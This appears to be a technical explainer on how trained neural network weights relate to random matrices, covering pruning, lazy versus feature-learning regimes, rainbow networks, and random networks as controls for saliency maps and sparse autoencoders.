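Pruning makes a network smaller by setting some of its weights to zero. The standard method removes the weights closest to zero. If the bulk of the spectrum were pure noise, a better method would be to remove the bulk instead. Berlyand, Bourdais and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko-Pastur Distribution*, compared the two on a vision transformer that classifies ImageNet photographs with 85.1% accuracy. They also tried a less literal use of the theory, in which the fitted bulk only guides how much to remove from each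 layer. This method first removes too many weights and then restores the most useful ones. After brief retraining, the accuracies were:

| Method | 30% of weights removed | 50% removed | 70% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| remove the smallest weights | 84.5% | 81.7% | 67.4% |
| remove the bulk | 84.6% | 82.6% | 71.5% |
| use the bulk as a guide, then restore weights | 84.6% | 83.3% | 77.9% |

Combining the first and third methods did slightly better still, with 83.4% at half the weights. Removing the bulk worked better than the standard method when many weights were cut, so the fitted edge helps to find weights the network doesn't need. But most of the improvement appeared only with the third method, and Berlyand and colleagues do not claim that every direction below the edge is noise. Layers of the same network also differed greatly. In one weight matrix, 99.7% of the spectrum belonged to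 the bulk and the Marchenko–Pastur law fitted almost perfectly, while in another only 73% belonged to the bulk and the fit was poor.

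## What does training add to random weights?

How far training moves the weights depends on how the network's outputs, learning rates and initial weights scale with its width. Under one scaling, each weight in a very wide network barely moves and the hidden layers keep their initial features, while under another, training substantially changes those features. The weights can contain a lot of randomness in both cases, but the networks can learn very different functions.

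### Why very wide networks can stay near their initial weights

Take a network with one hidden layer of n neurons and the output

f(x) = (1/√n) · Σ aᵢσ(wᵢ·x),

where the output weights aᵢ and the weighted sums wᵢ·x are of order 1 at the start. Suppose training has to change the output by about 1. If every weighted sum shifts by δ in the helpful direction, each neuron changes the output by about δ/√n, and all n neurons together change it by δ√n. A shift of 1/√n is therefore enough. With 10,000 neurons, this is only 0.01.

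Over such a small shift, the activation function is almost a straight line. Its curvature changes each neuron's contribution by about δ²/√n, which adds up to at most 1/√n over the whole layer. As the width grows, the output therefore becomes a linear function of the change in the weights:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀),

where θ holds all the weights and θ₀ their initial values. Training then amounts to linear regression on fixed features, namely the derivatives of the output at initialization. Only the inner products of these features matter, and they form the neural tangent kernel,

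K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀).

In the network above, K is an average over neurons, so when the layer is wide, it is nearly the same for every random draw. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced the kernel in 2018 and showed that it stays constant during training in the limit of infinite width.

With a squared-error loss and very small steps, the training error along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue λ shrinks as e^(−λt). If the kernel matrix is invertible, the final prediction for a new input x is

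f(x; θ₀) + k(x)ᵀK⁻¹(y − f₀).

Here K is the kernel matrix of the training examples, k(x) holds the kernel values between x and each example, y holds the labels and f₀ holds the network's initial outputs on the examples. We can therefore compute the trained function from the initial network and the data without running gradient descent. In this regime, called lazy training, all the weights can change, but the features stay fixed, as in random-feature methods.

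### Scalings that allow feature learning

If we divide the sum by n instead of √n, which theorists call the mean-field scaling, shifts of δ in all the neurons change the output by only δ. To change the output by about 1, each weighted sum must shift by about 1, as much as its initial size, so the activation function's curvature matters. The learning rate has to grow with the width for this to happen in a reasonable time. The maximal update parametrization, or μP, extends this scaling to deeper networks by choosing the initial weights and learning rates so that each layer's own update changes that layer's signal by a noticeable share at any width.

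Increasing depth can make training lazy again. Dey and colleagues show this in a one-neuron model of L blocks, each of which adds L^(−α)·w₂w₁h to its input h. For the blocks together to change the output by a constant amount, each must contribute about 1/L, so each weight must change by about L^(α−1). The part of a block's contribution that is linear in these weight changes is then of order 1/L, while the part containing their product is of order L^(α−2), smaller by a factor of L^(α−1).

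With α = 1/2, which divides each contribution by √L, this factor is 0.1 at 100 blocks and keeps falling with depth. With α = 1, it does not fall. Dey and colleagues call a layer lazy with respect to some weights if the effect of updating them approaches the linear prediction as width and depth grow. This happens here whenever α is below 1.

Their 179-layer language models averaged 54.3% on a set of standard tasks with α = 1, 50.1% with α = 1/2 and 52.0% with μP, which does not adjust for depth. However, a learning rate tuned on a two-layer model suits deep models only with α = 1, so some of the difference may come from badly chosen learning rates rather than lazy training.

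### What frozen features can learn only at great cost

A single neuron is one of the simplest targets for a network to learn, because the network only has to find the right direction in the input space. Training cannot rotate frozen features towards that direction.

Suppose the inputs lie on a sphere in d dimensions and the target is a tanh neuron with an unknown direction. The target can be split into linear, cubic and higher-order parts. The purely cubic functions on the sphere form a space of about d³/6 dimensions (exactly 171,600 when d is 100). By symmetry, a random neuron's cubic part has the same average overlap with every direction in that space. N fixed features span at most N dimensions of it, so on average they capture at most N/171,600 of the cubic part. Ten thousand features therefore capture less than 6%, whereas a trainable neuron has only 100 weights to adjust.

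Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues proved a general version in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (2019). If the number of random features lies well between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), they can fit the polynomial part of the target up to degree ℓ and essentially nothing beyond it. The tangent features of a network with the same number of neurons reach one degree higher. With between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1) examples, even an infinitely wide lazy network learns at most degree ℓ.

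Yehudai and Shamir's *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* (2019) also shows that, for Gaussian inputs, random features cannot fit some single ReLU neurons to within a small fixed error unless the number of features or the size of their output weights grows exponentially with the input dimension d. The weights of these neurons grow as a power of d while the allowed error stays the same, so the fit must become more precise relative to the neuron's output as d increases. Gradient descent, however, can learn a single ReLU neuron.

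These theorems assume that inputs are spread evenly in all directions. Images vary mostly along far fewer directions, so the effective dimension d is smaller and frozen features do better than the formulas suggest.

### One large gradient step

When features do learn, the first departure from randomness has a simple form. In the network with one hidden layer, gradient descent initially moves neuron i's weights in proportion to

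aᵢ · average of y σ′(wᵢ·x) x,

where the average runs over the training examples and the network's own output is still small enough to ignore. The slope σ′ varies from neuron to neuron, but it has a mean μ. Replacing σ′ with μ turns the update into aᵢμβ, where β is the average of y·x. Every neuron then moves along the same vector β, by an amount proportional to its output weight. The update to the whole weight matrix is therefore close to μaβᵀ, a matrix of rank one. What remains of the slopes adds much less in any single direction.

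Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues proved this in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* (2022) for networks in which the numbers of neurons, inputs and examples grow in proportion. Since aβᵀ has no special relation to the initial weights, the outlier threshold from the previous section applies, and a strong enough step produces an outlier.

An outlier alone does not give the network useful nonlinear features. With 1,000 neurons, a rank-one update of strength 2 is enough to create an outlier in a square matrix. But the update is spread over all the neurons, so it changes a typical weighted sum by only 2/√1,000, or about 0.06, compared with an initial size of 1. Each neuron responds almost linearly to such a small change. Ba and colleagues proved that after a step of this order, refitting the output layer gives better results than the initial random features but cannot beat the best linear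 model. With a step about √n times larger, the neurons respond nonlinearly to β·x. For some targets, the network then outperforms a wide range of random features and kernels.

The first step also captures only the linear part of the target, because β measures the correlation between the labels and the inputs. This correlation is zero on average if the target is g² − 1, where g is the input's component along some direction, or if the labels are pure noise. But with as many examples as input coordinates, chance correlations still give β a length about equal to the size of a typical label. A large step can therefore produce an outlier even when the labels are pure noise.

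### An outlier that appears and vanishes

Longer training can hide an outlier again. In *Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow*, Coeurdoux, Ferré and Bouchaud (2026) analysed a linear model consisting of a single matrix A, which starts random and is trained on noisy examples. The correct matrix is the rank-one matrix θvvᵀ, where v is a unit vector and θ is the strength. The inputs vary strongly along half of the directions and more weakly along the other half. Gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with tiny steps, fits A along the strong directions first.

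Suppose the inputs are ten times weaker along the weak directions than along the strong ones. At time t, training has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−t) of the pattern along the strong directions and 1 − e^(−t/100) along the weak ones. At t = 5, these fractions are 99% and 5%. By t = 500, both exceed 99%, but training has also fitted noise along the weak directions. Fitting label noise through inputs that are ten times weaker takes weights ten times larger, so these weights end up with about ten times as much noise as the others. Small eigenvalues amplify noise in the same way at the peak of double descent.

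The extra noise widens the bulk of the spectrum of A + Aᵀ until it can absorb the outlier. In simulations with θ = 6, the outlier appeared at intermediate times and later disappeared. The top eigenvector's overlap with v peaked in between, so there is a best time to stop training. A weaker pattern may never produce an outlier, and a strong enough one produces an outlier that remains. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, an outlier does not disappear once it has appeared. Coeurdoux and colleagues derived the threshold for an outlier at each time, but the claim that only these three outcomes are possible is a conjecture.

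The pattern's contribution to A keeps growing with time, but the noise grows more. The outlier therefore vanishes from the spectrum even though the network has not unlearned the pattern.

The same sequence occurred in a two-layer tanh network, where outliers aligned with the pattern appeared in both layers at the same time and later vanished from both. In a one-layer attention model, it occurred only in the value matrix. The key matrix also had outliers, but they were perpendicular to the pattern, so they did not show that the model had learned it.

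### The rainbow model

A rank-one update describes one training step. At initialization, each neuron's weight vector is drawn from a distribution with the same variance in every direction. Full training might change that distribution without determining the individual neurons, so the trained weights could still be random draws from the new distribution.

Guth, Ménard and colleagues (2023), in *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes*, developed this idea for deep networks. In the Gaussian version of their model, a layer's weight matrix is

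W = G C^(1/2),

where G has independent standard Gaussian entries and C is the covariance of the weight vectors. The factor C^(1/2) stretches the layer's input along some directions and shrinks it along others, and G then mixes the result at random. An untrained layer has C equal to the identity. In trained networks, C has a few large eigenvalues, so each layer first reduces its input to a few important directions and then expands it again with random features.

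Drawing each layer's weights independently would fail, because each layer has to work with the output of the layer before it. Suppose two networks have different first-layer weights drawn from the same distribution. If the layers are wide, the inner product between the activations for any two inputs is nearly the same in both networks. Two sets of vectors with the same inner products can differ only by a rotation or reflection, so the second network's first layer holds the same information as the first network's, but in rotated coordinates.

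The next layer has to undo this rotation. Suppose two inputs produce the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) in one network, and the same activations rotated by a quarter turn, (0, 1) and (−1, 0), in the other. A second-layer neuron with weights (3, 1) gives 3 and 1 in the first network. In the second, the same weights would give 1 and −3, but the rotated weights (−1, 3) give 3 and 1 again.

To sample a new network from a trained one, Guth and colleagues therefore proceed layer by layer:

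1. Draw the first layer's weights using the trained network's first covariance.
2. Run the training images through both networks and find the rotation that best aligns the new activations with the trained network's. A singular value decomposition of the covariance between the two sets of activations gives the answer directly.
3. Draw the next layer's weights using the trained network's covariance for that layer, and rotate them to match the new activations.
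4. Repeat for the remaining layers, and rotate the trained output weights in the same way.

They proved that networks sampled like this all approach the same function as their layers widen. The proof does not show that training produces such networks. The convergence rate it guarantees also becomes very slow when the eigenvalues of the activations' covariance fall off as one over their rank, which is roughly the decay they measured. In practice, the activations still converged.

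### Resampling trained networks

Guth and colleagues tested the model on scattering networks, whose spatial filters are fixed wavelets and which learn only how to combine channels. With seven hidden layers and the largest width tested, the accuracies on CIFAR-10 were:

| Network | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| trained normally | 92% |
| all hidden layers resampled, output weights realigned | 85% |
| all hidden layers resampled, output layer retrained | 89% |

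Replacing every learned hidden weight with a new random draw preserved most of the accuracy, although it almost doubled the error rate, from 8% to 15%. Most methods that use fixed convolutional kernels reach less than 83% accuracy. Guth and colleagues point out an exception, a kernel from an infinitely wide untrained convolutional network that reaches 90%. The comparison with 83% is therefore weak evidence that the learned covariances are necessary, since the architecture also affects accuracy.

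The resampled weights also contain information from training, because their covariances came from a single trained network. The covariance of a layer's weights determines all of the layer's singular values and their input directions. Resampling only scrambles how those directions are divided among the neurons. The experiment shows that this division matters little in wide scattering networks, so most of what they learned is not stored in particular neurons.

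Much of the covariance was also unnecessary. In a smaller network with 128-neuron layers, keeping only about 30 directions in a layer preserved the network's accuracy. In the early layers, these directions lay mostly along the main directions in which the layer's inputs vary, which can be found without labels. The labels mattered more in deeper layers.

Guth and colleagues also trained 50 networks, averaged their covariances after alignment, and divided this average out of each network's weights. If the model holds, only the random matrix G should remain. After the division, the share of eigenvalues outside the Marchenko–Pastur bulk was 2% in the second layer, 4% in the fourth and 8% in the sixth, where it had been over 25%. This suggests that the covariance accounts for most of the departure from a random spectrum, with no need for the power laws that Martin and Mahoney proposed. The large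 eigenvalues fell off exponentially with rank. A good match does not prove that G is Gaussian, because by universality non-Gaussian random matrices can produce the same bulk.

Measurements during training suggest why the model works. Along each important direction, training increased the spread of the weights across neurons but mostly preserved the neurons' relative positions. For example, a neuron that started with a large positive weight along a direction ended with a larger one. The trained weights were close to the initial weights multiplied by C^(1/2), so dividing out the covariance nearly recovers the initial weights. The features change substantially, unlike in lazy training, but the weights still retain detailed information about their initial values.

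### Where a single Gaussian fails

The Gaussian version gets worse as the networks get narrower. At the widths people use, it is inadequate on ImageNet, which has larger and more varied photographs. It also relies on the fixed wavelets. Ordinary convolutional networks learn filters that respond to edges of a particular orientation and scale, and no single Gaussian distribution produces a set of such filters.

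A covariance cannot represent specialized neurons. In a layer with 100 inputs, for example, each neuron might have a single nonzero weight, +10 or −10, on an input chosen at random. The average squared weight on each input is then 1 and the weights on different inputs are uncorrelated, so the covariance is the identity, the same as for an untrained layer. Resampling would replace each of these neurons with one that has random weights on all 100 inputs. Guth and colleagues suggest using mixtures of Gaussians instead, with a different covariance for each group of neurons.

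The more general rainbow model, which allows any distribution, may still hold in these cases, but the evidence is partial. In ResNet-18, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, the activations of most layers became more similar across networks as width increased. In the last few layers, the difference between networks was still about as large as the activations themselves at the greatest width tested.

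### Learning the covariance directly

Instead of fitting a covariance to trained weights, *HalfNet* trains the covariance itself. In Alpaydın (2026), *HalfNet*, each hidden neuron's weight vector is

r = Bz + σ⊙ε,

where z and ε are random vectors that never change after the first draw, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Training adjusts the matrix B and the vector σ, which all the neurons in a layer share, plus a scale and a bias for each neuron. B has k columns, so it can stretch the weights along at most k directions.

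On MNIST with 64 hidden neurons, test accuracy was 94.3% with k = 8 and 95.3% with k = 16, compared with 97.1% for a fully trained network. On CIFAR-10, Alpaydın used a trained convolutional layer followed by a HalfNet layer of 256 neurons. With k = 32, it matched full training using about an eighth of the parameters. Applying the same method to the convolutional layer lowered accuracy.

These results show that a layer can work well with few trained numbers, but not that its random numbers could be replaced with a new draw. z is fixed during training, so B can adapt to that particular draw. If k equalled the number of neurons, B could produce any weight matrix from almost any z. Guth and colleagues' experiment is a stricter test because it draws new random numbers after training.

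### Predicting the test error of structured random networks

Random-feature theory extends to layers with a learned covariance. In *Asymptotics of Learning with Deep Structured (Random) Features*, Schröder, Dmitriev and colleagues (2024) derived the test error of a network whose hidden layers are fixed and whose output layer is fitted by ridge regression. Their formula depends on the covariance of the features and its relation to the target. It becomes exact as the numbers of examples and neurons grow in proportion, with an error of order 1/√n for n examples.

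For Gaussian rainbow networks, they also derived the covariance of the features from the weight matrices, one layer at a time. Each layer's weight covariance may depend on the weights of the layers below, which allows for the rotations. In experiments, the formula matched the learning curves of some networks trained by gradient descent in the lazy regime.

The theory takes the weight covariances as given, so it cannot predict which ones training will produce. It also assumes that the features are fixed before the examples for training the output layer are drawn. So the theorem does not cover ordinary training, where the same examples shape both the features and the output weights.

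### Thirteen parameters for MNIST weights

In *Approximate Gaussianity Beyond Initialisation in Neural Networks*, Hirst and Ramgoolam (2025) trained 1,000 networks on MNIST from different random starts, each with three hidden layers of ten neurons. They modelled the 10 × 10 weight matrices with a Gaussian distribution that has 13 parameters, two for means and 11 for variances and covariances. It is the most general Gaussian that stays the same if one renumbers a matrix's rows and columns in the same way.

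After training, the weights no longer fitted a model of independent Gaussian weights with the initial variance. The averages of 13 simple sums, such as the sum of all squared weights, differed from their initial values by a mean of 64 standard errors. Hirst and Ramgoolam fitted a 13-parameter model to these averages and used it to predict the averages of 39 other sums, which involve products of three or four weights. All 39 predictions were well within one standard deviation of the measured averages.

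That standard deviation measures the spread between networks and is about 32 times the standard error of an average over 1,000 networks. A prediction off by 0.2 standard deviations would therefore be off by more than six standard errors. The model approximates a single small network well, but the test does not show that the trained weights are exactly Gaussian.

Hirst and Ramgoolam's model fit worse as they increased the width of networks with two hidden layers from 10 to 640. The largest discrepancies were in the sums of the cubes and fourth powers of the weights. This seems to contradict Guth and colleagues, whose Gaussian model, the rainbow network, improves with width, but the two models differ greatly. The rainbow network has a full covariance matrix for each layer, while Hirst and Ramgoolam's model has 13 parameters at every width.

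The test also becomes stricter as the width grows. For independent Gaussian weights, the sum of fourth powers varies between networks by about 33% at width 10 but only 0.5% at width 640. A 5% error in the model's prediction is therefore 0.15 standard deviations at width 10 and about 10 at width 640. The same small departure from a Gaussian distribution could go unnoticed in the narrow network and look like a serious failure in the wide one.

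## What does a random network show when it serves as a control?

A trained network and a random one share an architecture, inputs and often much of the randomness in their weights. Any of these can produce a result that seems to come from training. Some researchers therefore repeat their measurements on a network with random weights, which extends the null hypothesis from weight matrices to methods for explaining what networks do. As with the gaps between Hessian eigenvalues, a result that is the same on both networks is not by itself evidence of learning.

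*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this comparison into a statistical test. If we apply a method to B random networks and k of them score at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is (k + 1)/(B + 1). Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 random networks, and with only one, the p-value can't be below 0.5. A single random network can still be informative if the score hardly varies between random draws of the weights.

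### Saliency maps

The use of random networks as controls began with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input, usually an image, that seem to matter for a network's answer. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) randomized an image classifier's weights block by block, from the output to the input. The simplest maps, which show the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel, changed as expected. Another method, guided backpropagation, sets negative gradients to zero on the way back through each ReLU. Its maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random, so they could not show what the network had learned.

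These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that uses no trained network. This can happen in a network with only one 3 × 3 filter, a ReLU and a final sum. The gradient at a pixel depends on the filter and on which of the nine nearby ReLUs are active. In a uniform area the pattern of active ReLUs is the same everywhere, but it changes at an edge, so edges can show up in the map even if the filter is random.

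The result of the test can depend on how one compares the maps. With methods that multiply the gradient by the input, a bird was still recognizable in the maps after several blocks had been randomized. The absolute values of the maps also stayed correlated, but the correlation between the signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

The result of the control also depends on the images. If an image contains only one object, a map that traces its edges looks right whether or not it depends on the network. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted that object, and its maps clearly differed from those of a random network.

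### What each control holds fixed

Researchers use "random network" for several different controls:

| Control | What it keeps | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| new random initialization | architecture and inputs | everything training did to the weights, including their scale |
| random weights with the trained mean and variance | also the scale of each weight matrix | all other learned structure |
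| shuffled weights | the exact values in each matrix | the positions of those values |
| random weights in some layers | learned weights in the other layers | what the chosen layers learned |
| training on shuffled labels | architecture, inputs and training method | the relation between inputs and labels |

*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes shuffling a layer's trained weights as an alternative to drawing new random ones. The two methods can produce different results if training has made a few weights very large, as it seems to in the overfitted networks described earlier. Shuffling keeps those large weights, while Gaussian weights with the same variance will rarely include any that large.

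Randomizing only some layers shows whether a method is sensitive to those layers. But the layers above them receive signals unlike those in training, so a large change in the method's result doesn't prove that the randomized layers held the relevant information.

Adebayo and colleagues also used the last control in the table, training networks on shuffled labels until training accuracy exceeded 95%. These networks learned a lot, but nothing about how images relate to their correct labels.

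### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to approximate a model's activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each dictionary entry, called a latent, will correspond to a single concept.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained such autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used four versions of each model:

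- the trained model
- the model at initialization
- a model with Gaussian weights that matched the mean and variance of each trained matrix
- the same, but with the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens) left in place

In a further control, the trained model received a new random vector for each occurrence of a token, so no token had a consistent representation.

The latents were scored automatically. A language model read passages in which a latent was active, described what activated it, and then used the description to judge whether highlighted tokens in other passages activated the latent. With 100 latents per autoencoder, the scores for the trained and random versions of the largest model overlapped, while the control with random input vectors stayed near chance. Random models scored relatively low at the smallest sizes, but the gap between random and trained models narrowed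 at larger sizes. The autoencoders also often reconstructed the activations of trained and random models with similar accuracy.

The random models' latents were easy to describe because many responded to a single word. In one model at initialization, a latent in layer 12 was active on "trainers" whether the passage was about tennis coaches, medical simulators or running shoes, so it responded to the word regardless of its meaning. Such latents can arise in a random transformer because a token starts with the same vector wherever it occurs. The control with random input vectors removes this consistency and scored low, which fits this explanation.

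Random layers can also preserve sparse structure in their inputs. Suppose an activation vector is x = Dz, where the columns of D are dictionary directions and most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which changes the dictionary directions but leaves the sparse z the same. In small experiments, random layers with a ReLU even seemed to make word vectors sparser. Heap and colleagues do not determine whether preserving or creating sparsity matters more in transformers.

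A different measure, the entropy of each latent's activation across tokens, did separate the trained models from the random ones. This entropy is 0 bits if only one token activates the latent and 3 bits if the activation is spread evenly over eight. Heap and colleagues found that it rose with depth in trained models but not in random ones. Entropy was also high when the inputs were noise, so high entropy alone is not a sign of abstract concepts. But only the trained model had latents that responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions.

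The result may be specific to language. Heap and colleagues cite an earlier study of transformers that process chess games, in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. Useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, do not correspond to single input tokens.

### Tests that use known concepts

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, compared one layer of a trained Pythia model with a billion parameters with the same layer at initialization. Several of their tests use texts with known labels:

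| Measure | What it tests | Which model scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| sparse probing | whether a few latents are enough to classify texts, for example by topic | trained, clearly |
| spurious correlation removal | whether deleting the latents for one concept, such as gender, stops a classifier from relying on it | trained, clearly |
| normalized KL divergence | how well the reconstructed activations preserve the model's predictions | trained, clearly |
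| automated interpretability | whether a description predicts when a latent is active | trained, slightly |
| targeted probe perturbation | whether deleting the latents for one class harms only that class's classifier | random |

Part of the gap in sparse probing comes from the language models themselves. A classifier that used the raw activations, without an autoencoder, was 94% accurate on the trained model and 84% on the random one. The 84% also shows how much information about its input a random network can pass on. Karvonen and colleagues caution that they designed these measures to compare autoencoders on the same model, and that the random model's lower starting accuracy can distort the perturbation score.

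Two of the five measures, targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal, are questionable for another reason. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that the score for targeted probe perturbation can fall as an autoencoder trains, which would make an untrained one look better. In a synthetic test with known features, spurious correlation removal ranked a perfect autoencoder below 11 of 35 trained ones. Sparse probing tracked the correct features reasonably well, so it is better evidence that the trained and random models differ.

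### Randomizing the autoencoder instead

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and randomized part of the autoencoder. An autoencoder's encoder decides which latents are active, and its decoder contains their directions. Two of the baselines froze one of these parts at random values. A third, the soft-frozen decoder, let each direction move but required a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start. For one type of autoencoder on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, the scores were:

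| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Automated interpretability scores were also close, at 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoder and 0.88 with a soft-frozen decoder. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained autoencoders, so high scores on these tests don't show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. They call this a criticism of current evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

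To say that the baselines match the trained autoencoder is too strong, because the comparison uses whichever baseline does best on each measure, and no single baseline does well on all of them. In tests across three layers from two language models, the fully trained autoencoder was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing.

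The causal editing test replaces some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", for example, to make the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language. The score averages success at the intended change with success at leaving other facts alone, so an edit that does nothing would score about 0.5. The frozen decoder scored 0.55, barely above that. On a later layer even the fully trained autoencoder scored only 0.51, so little can be concluded from the baselines' similar scores there.

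The soft-frozen decoder, which came closest overall, is not really random, because its limit on movement leaves plenty of room for learning. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with almost any other direction. By comparison, two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of only about 0.02.

Reconstruction accuracy was often similar for trained and random language models, but always higher for fully trained autoencoders than for partly random ones. An autoencoder can learn to reconstruct the activations of a random model, so good reconstruction is evidence that the autoencoder has learned something, but not that the language model has. It also doesn't show that the autoencoder has found the right features. In a synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues, three of four autoencoder designs explained about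 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true features.

### What a shared score leaves open

A trained network and a random one can get the same score because the method is insensitive to the differences between them, as with guided backpropagation, or because both have the property being measured, as with latents for single words. Neither case shows that the networks compute the same thing. The trained and random versions of the largest Pythia model had similar interpretability scores, but only the trained one could predict text.

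A property that a random network shares can still matter in a trained one. For example, a trained language model may use its single-word latents to make predictions, even though similar latents exist before training. To test whether it does, researchers have to change those latents and measure the effect on the model's output, because a comparison with a random network doesn't measure that effect.

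A difference between the trained and random networks' scores is also ambiguous, because training changes simple properties such as the scale of the weights. In Heap and colleagues' experiments, random models with weights scaled to match the trained models resembled them more closely than the models at initialization did. Some of the gap between a trained network and its starting point may therefore come from larger weights rather than learned concepts.
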